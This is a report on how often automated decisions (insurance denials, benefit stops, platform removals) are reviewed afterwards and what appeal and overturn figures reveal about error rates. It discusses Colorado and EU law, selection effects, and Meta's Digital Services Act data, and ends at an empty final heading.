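# How Often Automated Decisions Are Reviewed After the Fact, and What Review Finds

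## What counts as reviewing an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person, or about something they have put online, made by software alone or by a human who normally follows the software's output. Lenders refuse applications this way, banks close accounts, benefit agencies stop payments or send debt notices, and online platforms remove posts and suspend users. A decision that goes against the person is called an adverse decision, and the law or the institution's own rules often let the person challenge it. Institutions can also re-examine their decisions without a challenge, and regulators, auditors and journalists sometimes examine them too.

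Review after the fact means any of these later checks. It does not include a clerk's confirmation of the software's recommendation before the letter goes out. That confirmation is part of the institution's decision, so a later reviewer has to judge the clerk's work along with the software's.

### One refused claim

Suppose a health insurer refuses to pay for a scan that a woman's doctor has ordered. Software compared the request with the insurer's criteria and recommended refusal, and an employee agreed. If the refusal was a mistake, the case may have to go through notice, reasons, internal review, external review and court before anyone corrects it, and the case can stop at any stage.

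*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024), a set of recommendations on government AI systems, treats notice as a precondition for any challenge and recommends telling people when an automated process decided their case "in whole or part". Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a statute that becomes applicable in January 2027, covers software that materially influences decisions on insurance claims, lending, jobs, housing, education, health care and public benefits. A company must tell people in advance that it uses such software, but a prominent public notice or a link close to the transaction is enough. After an adverse outcome, the company has thirty days to give the person a description of the decision and the software's part in it.

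The woman and her doctor also need to know which criterion the scan failed and what evidence would change the answer. The Colorado act requires the company to describe the decision in plain language and to offer a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data used. The company may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. A letter could plausibly meet all these requirements without telling the doctor what she needs to know, although the state attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to write rules that clarify the disclosures. Many people would give up at this point because they wouldn't know what to dispute.

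An internal review is a second look by the institution that made the decision. The reviewer could be a clerk who runs the same software again or a doctor who reads the whole file afresh. The Colorado act has a fairly demanding definition of "meaningful human review": the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, must have enough information to understand the software's output, and must not simply default to that output. But companies owe such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, omits this condition when it describes the right. The act's list of definitions doesn't include the phrase "commercially reasonable", so what the condition means will depend a good deal on the attorney general's rules.

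The act also lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The woman can have a wrong diagnosis in the insurer's file corrected, but if the software scored an accurate file badly, she would have to ask for human review instead.

If the insurer upholds its refusal, she may be able to seek an external review from a tribunal, an ombudsman or another body outside the company. Not every right to challenge a decision includes one. The consumer rights in the Colorado act go no further than the company's own reconsideration. She also cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it, so she would have to sue under another law. She would probably need a lawyer too. Landau and colleagues point out that many people who lose government benefits cannot pay for one, and that organisations offering free legal help have very little capacity.

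The refused scan is a case of prior authorization, the approval that a US health insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. Health insurance belongs in this report alongside credit, benefits and online content because it has some of the best published figures on denials and appeals, and because insurers are automating more of these decisions.

### Who starts the review

The woman's appeal is a challenge by the affected person, which happens only if she files it. The insurer could also start a review without a complaint. In a random re-check, it would draw 500 of last year's refusals at random and have doctors examine each one afresh. In a system audit, it would examine how the software performs across all its cases, for instance whether it refuses one group of patients more often than another. A regulator, a public auditor, a legislature or a newspaper may also conduct an outside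 investigation.

Political scientists have older terms for much of this. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided the US Congress's oversight of executive agencies into "police patrols" and "fire alarms". On a police patrol, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2026) to find and remedy violations, and the surveillance itself discourages them. With a fire alarm, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from Congress's goals and seek a remedy. The manual's examples are the annual budget hearing, which is a patrol, and the 2014 scandal over waiting times at veterans' health facilities, an alarm that Congress investigated after reports by CNN and the department's inspector general.

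McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer alarms. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at MIT, Magazinnik explains that patrols are expensive, while alarms shift the cost of monitoring to interest groups and direct legislators to problems that voters care about and will credit them for solving. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress would keep up its oversight because alarms cost it almost nothing, and that the bureaucracy was highly accountable as a result.

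An appeal system for automated decisions is fire-alarm oversight, because review starts when someone challenges a decision. A random re-check is police-patrol oversight, because it happens whether or not anyone has complained. Outside investigations can be either. A regulator that acts only on complaints is doing fire-alarm oversight, whereas the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is doing police-patrol oversight when it updates its list of high-risk government operations, typically every two years.

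McCubbins and Schwartz's optimism about alarms applies less well to automated decisions. They were thinking of organised interest groups as well as individual citizens, and an organised group can follow an agency's decisions for years. The woman with the refused scan sees only one decision, so she cannot tell whether the software refuses such scans too often. A patient whose claim the software wrongly approved has no reason to raise an alarm.

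Ten years later Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, were more guarded about where legislators get their information. Monitoring an agency directly takes the time that delegation was supposed to save. The agency can report on itself, but although it knows the most, it may not want to share what it knows. Reports from outsiders require little effort from the legislator, but outsiders have their own interests and may mislead. If legislators cannot tell helpful actions from harmful ones by any of these means, delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Lupia and McCubbins thought Congress could usually avoid this by shaping the incentives of the people who inform it. A regulator that supervises an insurer is in much the same position. It can examine files itself, read the insurer's figures or listen to patients, and each source has the corresponding weakness.

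The kind of error matters as well. Landau and colleagues list several ways in which a decision can go wrong, and the routes to review are not equally good at finding them:

- The data about one person may be inaccurate. The person affected is often best placed to notice this, provided the institution discloses the data.
- The software may misapply the rules of the programme, so that everyone in the same position gets the same wrong answer. A successful appeal then corrects one case, unless somebody traces the fault back to the software.
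- A human may misread an unclear recommendation. A reviewer who looks only at the software will miss it.
- A probabilistic tool gets some share of cases wrong even when everything works as designed. It takes a check across many cases to find out how large that share is.

Studying appeals together can still help an institution find the wider faults. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the volume and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. Many challenges to one kind of decision are a good reason for an agency to review those decisions itself.

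### The measures

Most published figures on challenges are one of a few easily confused ratios. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests in a year. Patients appeal 200 of the refusals, and the insurer fully or partly reverses 120 of those 200.

The **appeal rate** is the share of adverse decisions that someone formally challenges, here 2%. The **overturn rate** is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer wholly or partly reverses the original decision, here 60%. The **reversal share** is the share of all adverse decisions that end in a reversal on appeal:

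reversal share = appeal rate × overturn rate = 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or 1.2%

The multiplication works only if every appeal gets a decision. If patients withdraw 50 of the 200 appeals and the insurer reverses 90 of the other 150, the overturn rate is still 60%, but the reversal share drops to 0.9%. Each stage of review also has its own rates. If ten of the patients who lost go to an external reviewer and five win, the external overturn rate is 50% of those ten cases.

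The insurer in this example reverses about 1% of all its refusals but 60% of those that are appealed, so the insurer and a critic could truthfully cite very different figures. Neither figure is an error rate for all 10,000 refusals, because the 9,800 that nobody appealed may be quite different from the 200 that were appealed.

### How much of the decision is automated

Software might refuse a request for a scan and send the refusal letter with no employee involved. It might recommend a refusal to an employee who has a minute for each file and nearly always agrees. It might only produce a score that determines which requests an employee examines closely, or summarise the doctor's notes and leave the judgment to a human. The term "automated" can describe much of this range, and legislators have drawn the line at different points. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),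 the EU's main privacy law, concerns "exclusively automated" decisions, as AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, puts it. Colorado's law is much broader and covers tools whose output helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, and the law excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise material for a human reader.

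Published records seldom show where in this range a particular decision fell. One likely reason is that institutions can comply with the rules without distinguishing the categories. A person told that software decided a case "in whole or part" does not know which. The Colorado act requires companies to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to demonstrate compliance. It gives software version identifiers and change logs as examples, but not a count of the refusals that software made unaided. An employee's approval also looks the same in a database whether the employee studied the file for an hour or accepted the recommendation unread. A count of an insurer's or an agency's refusals will therefore often mix decisions that software made alone with decisions in which it did little, and readers cannot separate them.

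Thin records also make a single case harder to review. Landau and colleagues argue that when someone challenges a decision, the agency must be able to reproduce it by getting the same output from the same inputs. That requires version control and careful record-keeping, because the agency may have updated the software by the time of the appeal.

### Legal rights in late 2026

The central provision in the EU remains Article 22 of the GDPR, which AK Europa describes as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions for cases such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. In the Delft doctoral thesis *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interprets Article 22(3) as a right to contest that consists of an explanation, human intervention and a means of appeal.

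The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states then seemed to drop the change. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of their first compromise text no longer contained it. They agreed on a joint position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council would now negotiate with the other EU institutions. Article 22 stays as it is unless those negotiations lead to a new law.

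The EU, by contrast, has already delayed the AI Act's obligations for "high-risk" systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas. High-risk systems inside regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow creation of national oversight arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

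In the United States, the source of the right depends on who made the decision. Landau and colleagues note that when a government agency makes a decision about an individual, constitutional due process often requires some way to contest it. They cite *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that the opportunity to be heard must suit the capacities and circumstances of the people concerned. Lenders must notify consumers under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, in some cases, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Colorado's new act lets a lender rely on those federal notices instead of sending a second one, if they also contain what the state requires.

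Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and later postponed its start to 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed its repeal and replacement on 14 May 2026. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls the replacement far narrower and attributes the change to years of industry criticism of the old law's breadth and its burden on businesses. The new act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

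Even if the act takes effect on schedule, it will not cover many of the automated decisions discussed in this report. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes content moderation and activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. If a platform deletes someone's post or a bank's fraud software blocks their account, the act will probably not give them a right to human review.

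## What appeal figures can and cannot say about error

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests for scans in a year. Patients appeal 100 of the denials, and the insurer's reviewers reverse 80 and uphold 20. The appeal rate is 10%, the overturn rate is 80% of appeals, and the reversal share is 8% of all denials. These figures don't establish how many of the 1,000 denials were wrong.

If the reviewers are always right, the 80 reversed denials were mistakes and the 20 upheld ones were not. Nobody reviewed the other 900. The insurer therefore made between 80 mistakes (8%), if all 900 were correct, and 980 (98%), if all were wrong. The appeal records cannot narrow this range. Its width, 90 percentage points, is the share of denials that nobody appealed.

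A random re-check can narrow it. Suppose doctors re-check 250 of the 1,000 denials and find 30 wrong. That is 12%, which suggests about 120 wrong denials in total. Appeals corrected 80 of them, or two thirds, and missed 40. A sample of 250 is small, though. The usual 95% margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so appeals may have caught anything from about half of the errors to nearly all of them. (The US Department of Labor has a programme of this kind for denied unemployment claims.)

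Without the re-check, the same appeal record would fit any of these totals:

| Wrong denials in total | Wrong among the 900 that nobody appealed | Share of errors corrected on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 (0%) | 100% |
| 120 | 40 (4%) | 67% |
| 400 | 320 (36%) | 20% |
| 800 | 720 (80%) | 10% |
| 980 | 900 (100%) | 8% |

Applying the 80% overturn rate to the 900 unappealed denials would bring the total to 800, more than six times the number that the re-check suggests.

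### Why the overturn rate does not carry over

If 120 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, patients appealed 80 of those but only 20 of the 880 correct ones. The overturn rate would then be high because patients mostly appealed when they had a good case. This distortion, called a selection effect, arises because appealed cases differ from the rest.

The distortion could also run the other way. Perhaps the software often misreads records from small clinics that have no staff to file appeals. The 900 would then include many of the worst mistakes. Nobody can tell from the appeal figures which of these is happening.

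Computer scientists call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending, in which a company wanted to know whether software could make better decisions than its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the software would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the software would have approved. For those loans, an evaluator can only calculate the best and worst cases, by assuming that all of the applicants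 would have repaid or that none would. The range from 8% to 98% comes from the same reasoning.

Statisticians can replace a range with a single estimate by adding assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this by assuming, roughly, that among cases with the same recorded facts, chance determines which outcomes are observed. For appeals, this would mean that two patients with identical files are equally likely to appeal whether or not their denials were mistaken. That is hard to believe, since patients and doctors often appeal because of things they know that are not in the file.

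Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around the problem by using differences in leniency between human decision-makers. A lenient judge releases more defendants, so researchers can observe more outcomes. The closest equivalent for appeals might be a hospital that appeals nearly every denial its patients receive. Its overturn rate would be a better guide to the error rate, at least for that hospital's patients.

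Priest and Klein (1984) reached a similar conclusion about trials much earlier, arguing in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the disputes that go to trial are not a random or representative sample of all disputes. In their model, the two sides settle unless the plaintiff rates the plaintiff's chances so much higher than the defendant does that the gap outweighs the extra cost of a trial. Such gaps are largest in close cases. Klerman and Lee (2025) give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal borderline and the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation less favourable to the plaintiff, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees a 16% chance that the plaintiff will win. If both think the plaintiff's case is hopeless, the same difference in their estimates of the facts might give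 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap that hardly justifies a trial. Trials therefore consist largely of close cases, and Priest and Klein predicted that under certain conditions plaintiffs would win about half of them, whatever the law.

The prediction of 50% has held up poorly, but Klerman and Lee find strong support for the more basic claim about selection. The best test they know of is a study of medical malpractice by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, in which experts read the files of both settled and tried claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Klerman's own study of thirteenth-century English prosecutions found the opposite pattern. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases the parties had settled, and juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases but only 37% in the settled ones. Selection can therefore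 raise or lower a win rate. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found little or no selection, which Klerman and Lee regard as unusual.

An insurer can also approve the strongest appeals before a reviewer rules on them, which lowers its overturn rate without improving its denials.

Overturn rates can still be useful. Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's claim that nobody could infer anything about the law or its deciders from win rates. Under plausible conditions, differences in these rates between deciders or over time carry information. If an insurer's overturn rate jumps from 40% to 80% after it installs new software, that is a good reason to investigate the software, although a change in who appeals could also explain the jump.

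The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own systems, or nearly 50 million decisions. Even with this many appeals, the overturn rate alone doesn't show whether 30% of the decisions nobody appealed were wrong, or only 3%.

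### When appeals find the right cases

Because people choose whether to appeal, appeals can be a good way to correct errors even though they are a poor way to estimate how common errors are. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that people who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was mistaken. If people whose cases were wrongly decided are more likely to appeal, reviewers can concentrate on a small group of cases that contains many of the errors. This may cost less than making every original decision more careful. The losing party's knowledge also explains why that party starts the appeal, instead of the higher tribunal choosing which cases to reopen.

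Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) states the condition exactly. Let *Rc* be what a person can expect to gain from an appeal if the decision was wrong, *Rn* the expected gain if it was right, and *c* the cost of appealing. People appeal if and only if there was an error when

*Rc* > *c* > *Rn*

Suppose a scan is worth $1,000 to a patient, who has an 80% chance of winning an appeal if the denial was wrong and a 10% chance if it was right. The expected gain from appealing is $800 in the first case and $100 in the second. If the time and trouble of appealing are equivalent to losing $300, an appeal is worthwhile only for the wrongly denied. If they are equivalent to losing $50, everyone appeals, and a $200 fee would limit appeals to the wrongly denied. If they are equivalent to losing $900, nobody appeals, and the insurer or the state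 would have to provide a subsidy of, say, $400 to make appeals worthwhile for the wrongly denied.

If every wrongly denied patient appealed and no rightly denied patient did, the appeal rate would equal the error rate. In the example, the insurer would have made exactly 100 mistakes, and the reviewers would have failed to correct the 20 they upheld. The re-check suggests instead that about 40 wrongly denied patients didn't appeal and that 20 rightly denied patients did.

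Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, doubted that, even in theory, only the wrongly denied would keep appealing. A reviewer who knew that only they appealed would reverse every denial without reading the file, and then everyone would appeal. Shavell answered that reviewers should decide on the original record and draw no conclusion from the fact of an appeal. Teachers of civil procedure told him that citing that fact as a reason would be unseemly for an appeals judge, and perhaps grounds for reversal. For automated decisions, Schwartz's objection seems less serious than several others, because reviewers employed by the insurer have little reason to treat an appeal as evidence in the patient's favour.

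In practice, people may not know that they were wrongly treated. Shavell's article discusses imperfect information, and a patient who receives a vague letter about a decision by undisclosed software has very little information to judge whether it was wrong. An appeal that takes a retired lawyer an afternoon may also be beyond someone who is seriously ill, so a single fee or subsidy cannot lead both of them to appeal when they were wrongly treated and not otherwise.

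The argument also depends on the quality of the review. If the insurer's internal review only runs the same software on the same file, a wrongly denied patient is no more likely to succeed than anyone else. *Rc* and *Rn* are then equal, and no fee or subsidy can separate the two groups.

Very cheap appeals create the opposite problem, because people with weak cases file them too. Shavell (2010) notes in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that about three quarters of appeals in US courts fail. One reason he gives for excessive appeals is that appellants do not pay the other side's costs or the court's. But they may also ignore benefits to others. A patient who wins an appeal gains only one scan, even if the appeal exposes a fault affecting thousands of people.

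Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal makes deciders more careful, and that it can do so without many actual appeals if deciders anticipate them. A low appeal rate could therefore mean that the threat is working, or that patients have given up. When software makes the decisions, any such threat has to work through the managers who choose and adjust the software.

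### What a reversal proves

So far the example has treated all 80 reversals as mistakes by the insurer. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, discuss several other explanations for reversals of decisions about online content, and most of them apply to insurance too. The doctor may have sent a document that was missing from the original request. The reviewer may have given the patient the benefit of the doubt when the original decision-maker did not. The insurer may have paid as a gesture of goodwill or changed its policy in the meantime, or the reviewer may have made a mistake.

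If 30 of the 80 reversals depended on new documents, 10 on a more lenient standard and 5 on goodwill, only 35 would show that the original denial was wrong on the evidence and rules that applied at the time. The minimum error rate would then drop from 8% to 3.5%. Some of the 20 upheld denials may also have been wrong, and the 3.5% doesn't include those errors.

A denial caused by a missing document counts as correct when judging how the software handled the file. But the outcome was still wrong for the woman who needed the scan, and if the insurer never told her doctor which document it needed, its procedures may be at fault.

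### A lower limit that survives selection

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison work at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Their paper is theoretical, and they did not test it on any platform's records. They propose using appeals to establish a minimum number of errors, without trying to estimate the total. Let *F* be the number of wrongful removals, *R* the number of removals that the platform reversed on appeal, and ε the share of those reversals that were not real errors. Then

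*F* ≥ (1 − ε)*R*

The number of errors found on appeal is a valid minimum for the total number of errors, regardless of who appealed or why. If few people appeal, it will be far below the true total.

In their illustration, a platform with an error budget of 3% removes one million items, which allows for 30,000 wrongful removals. It later reverses 47,000 removals, or 4.7%. The platform therefore missed its target unless at least 36.2% of the reversals did not correct real errors. This is the break-even value of ε, calculated as 1 − 30,000/47,000. If all the reversals did correct real errors, the platform would know it had missed the target once about 64% of them were in, when the count passed 30,000.

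The paper sets out six assumptions, which in plainer words are:

- Every reversal in the count concerns one of the removals under examination. A reversal this year of a removal from last year does not belong in this year's figures.
- Each reversal concerns a different removal.
- The second reviewer saw the same evidence and applied the same policy and standard as the original decision.
- A genuine reversal means that the removal was wrong under the platform's own policy. The term ε allows for reversals that fail this condition or the previous one.
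- If the platform also uses an audit, the audit's confidence limits are reliable and its sample does not depend on who appealed. The basic check doesn't need this assumption.
- The platform set the error budget before it knew the results, and the budget applies to this particular group of removals.

"Wrong" here means contrary to the platform's policy, so an unfair policy applied consistently would produce no errors. The authors also warn that if the software and the reviewers misread a policy in the same way, the reviewers will uphold the wrong removals and the check will not detect them. In practice, they think an apparent breach most likely occurs because the platform has counted reversals from a different group of decisions.

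With a 5% error budget, the insurer's 80 reversals would exceed the budget by 30, and the break-even ε would be 37.5%. But if 45 of the 80 were not real errors, as supposed above, ε is 56%, which is above the break-even value, and the records no longer show a breach. With a 10% budget, the check finds no breach even if all 80 reversals were genuine, although the random re-check put the error rate at 12%. Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly that finding no breach does not show that the system is working well. In some cases the check could never find one. For example, if users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals cannot exceed a 3% budget, however many of the other removals are wrong.

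Agarwal and colleagues first built a check that compares the reversals with an audit, and concluded that it does not work. Suppose the random re-check implies that at most 155 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, but the insurer reversed 200 of them as genuine errors. Either the limit of 155 would be too low or one of the assumptions would be false, so the comparison would have exposed a faulty measurement. It would rarely detect that the software had got worse, because a sound re-check would find the additional errors and the limit would rise with them.

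### Accuracy defined by complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Agarwal and colleagues point out that neither the act nor the European Commission's reporting template specifies how to calculate accuracy, although platforms must disclose their method. A platform could re-examine a random sample of its removals, or it could define accuracy as the share of decisions that were not overturned after a complaint. The second method takes almost no extra work because the platform already has the records.

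By that second definition, the insurer in the example is 92% accurate. If its reviewers had granted only 40 appeals, it would be 96% accurate, and if no patient had appealed, it would be 100% accurate. The re-check would give 88% in all three cases. Complaints cannot be used to check the insurer's figure, because the insurer calculated it from them. Readers of the accuracy indicator in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), or in any other platform's report, therefore need to know which definition the platform used.

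Even a figure from a random sample would not be enough to check whether reversals exceed a platform's published error budget, as Agarwal and colleagues propose. The act requires platforms to report how accurate they were, but not to set a target in advance, so there is usually no published budget to compare with the reversals. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring one, but concede that platforms might respond by choosing a target so lax that they would always meet it. To address this, they would require platforms to publish the target they use internally and give a reason whenever they change it.

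## Platform records: removed content and suspended accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has probably produced the largest public record of challenges to automated decisions. When a platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons and a free way to complain. A user who loses the complaint can go to court or to a certified out-of-court dispute body, whose rulings do not bind the platform. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

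Platforms send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public Transparency Database. They also publish regular reports with totals for removals, complaints and reversals. These reports have had to follow a common template since those on the second half of 2025. "Very large" platforms and search engines, which reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, must also report details such as the accuracy of their software in each official EU language. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

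According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions, rather than in response to reports of illegal content.

### Facebook in the first half of 2025

Meta publishes enough detail about Facebook to estimate the appeal rate, overturn rate and reversal share for several kinds of decision. The figures below cover the EU from January to June 2025. "Organic" content is unpaid content, such as posts and comments.

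| | Removals or terminations | Complaints | Restored | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic content | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 9.5% | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts | 108,743,431 | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 3.5% | 22.7% | 0.8% |
| Marketplace listings | 10,088,825 | 141,491 | 11,558 | 1.4% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

Meta attributes 19.3 million of the organic removals (81%) to automation, along with 97% of the account terminations and 52% of the Marketplace removals.

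The ratios are approximate. Meta warns that some complaints concern decisions from earlier periods, and that some restorations follow complaints counted in earlier reports. This has little effect on the ratios if volumes are steady, but a surge in removals in June would lower the apparent appeal rate. Some restorations may also correct errors made before these six months, so their number is not a strict lower limit on the errors made in this period. Meta counts the complaints it received, not those it decided, so the true overturn rates are somewhat higher if users withdrew any.

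Much of the difference between the rows comes from spam and fake accounts. Facebook had about 264 million monthly users in the EU, so most of the 108.7 million terminated accounts cannot have belonged to ordinary users. Meta categorized 98% of the terminations as "account integrity", which presumably means mostly fake accounts, and people who run those in bulk have little reason to appeal. Users complained about 40% of the other 2.4 million terminations, and Meta restored 32% of the accounts they complained about. The reversal share for this group was therefore 12.6%, about sixteen times the figure for all accounts.

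Spam has a similar but weaker effect on organic content. It made up 46% of removals, and excluding it raises the appeal rate to 14.5% and the reversal share to 5.3%. The reason for the low appeal rate on Marketplace is less clear, but many sellers may find it quicker to post a new listing than to appeal.

The rates also vary a great deal with the rule that Meta thought the user had broken:

| Reason for removing organic content | Removed by automation | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversal share |
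|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 23.8% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 17.6% | 16% | 2.8% |

Meta reverses the same share of removals for hateful conduct as for cybersecurity. Users often contest hateful conduct removals but usually lose. They rarely contest cybersecurity removals, but Meta nearly always restores the post when they do. A random re-check of the other 97% of cybersecurity removals would be particularly informative.

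Overturn rates are lowest for bullying, violence and hateful conduct, where humans made at least half of the removals. This may be because software makes more mistakes than people do, but reviewers might also be reluctant to overrule colleagues, and it is easier to agree on whether a photograph shows a nipple than on whether a joke is bullying. The share of removals that were automated doesn't predict the overturn rate very well, since spam removals were almost entirely automated and Meta reversed only 27% of those that users contested.

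### An accuracy figure based on restorations

Meta's published indicator of accuracy is the "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. For Facebook and Instagram together, the rate was 4.1% for actions taken from January to June 2025, counting reversals up to the end of July, so unlike the ratios above, it is based on a single group of decisions. Meta calls the rate a "directionally approximate" indicator of accuracy, and like any figure based on reversals, it is not an error rate. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers, but its transparency report does not include the results.

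For organic content on Facebook, the rate ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. It is 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German, 20.6% in Spanish and 23.1% in Italian. All 24 languages are above the overall 4.1%, which may be partly because the overall figure includes Instagram and non-organic content. But even if all 786,034 restorations after complaints had followed automated removals, they would be only 4.1% of Facebook's 19.3 million automated removals of organic content. The language figures probably either leave out a lot of material with no identifiable language, such as images and spam links, or include many restorations that no user asked for.

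A shortage of reviewers who know the language does not seem to explain the high rates. Maltese has a high rate and Meta has only one reviewer for it, but Meta has none for Irish, where the rate is 6.3%, and 13 for Slovenian, which has the lowest rate of all. Italian has 343 reviewers and one of the highest rates. This may mean that the software is bad at Italian, but it may also mean that Italians complain more often or that Meta is better at correcting mistakes in Italian.

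### A median of 54 minutes

Meta took a median of 0.9 hours (54 minutes) to decide complaints from users whose content or accounts it had restricted on Facebook and Instagram. Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to decide such complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The short median raises doubts about whether humans decided the faster half of these complaints.

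Meta reviews all notices of illegal content on Facebook manually, and its median time for acting on them is 9.2 hours, about ten times its median for complaints. This gap raises doubts about how much of the complaint review humans do. The notices may take longer because they can require legal judgement, or because Meta gives complaints a shorter queue. But software may also settle many of the easy complaints, with a human approving the result or only supervising the process.

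Meta's reviewers could have looked briefly at every complaint counted in its Facebook report, even with their other work. The report lists about 10.5 million complaints of all kinds, or roughly 58,000 a day, including complaints from people who had reported content and some about advertising on Instagram. Meta had about 7,900 reviewers for the official EU languages and another 4,600 for content that requires no particular language, so each would have had to decide an average of fewer than five complaints a day. Their other work included first reviews, most Instagram complaints and, for many of them, content from outside the EU.

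The median includes the time a complaint spends waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. It also combines deleted comments with terminated accounts, although reviewing an account may require looking at years of posts. Meta's figures are compatible with careful review, with reviewers clicking to approve the software's decision, and with a mixture of the two. Meta could settle which of these happens by publishing how many complaints a human examined and for how long.

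### What users could tell the reviewer

In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta's complaint system may have breached the Digital Services Act. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence when they appealed. The Commission thought this made it hard for users to explain why they disagreed, and so made appeals less effective. Meta denied breaching the act.

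If the Commission was right that users could not add new evidence, the restorations on Facebook are stronger evidence of error than many other reversals, because Meta had usually judged the same material differently the second time. A more lenient second reviewer could still account for some of these cases. The restriction must also have caused some users to lose their appeals. Someone who had quoted a slur to criticise it, for example, could not point this out to a reviewer who had missed the context.

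The case ended without a decision on whether Meta had broken the law. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out. The commitments cover both the reporting of illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) notes that users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks, down from 11 to 20.

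Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (roughly, "Meta makes superficial improvements"), points out that Meta has avoided a fine while problems such as unjustified account suspensions remain unsolved. Other platforms also have weaknesses in this area. According to KPMG, complaint handling was among the duties that drew the most negative opinions in the yearly independent audits that the DSA requires.

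### Differences between platforms

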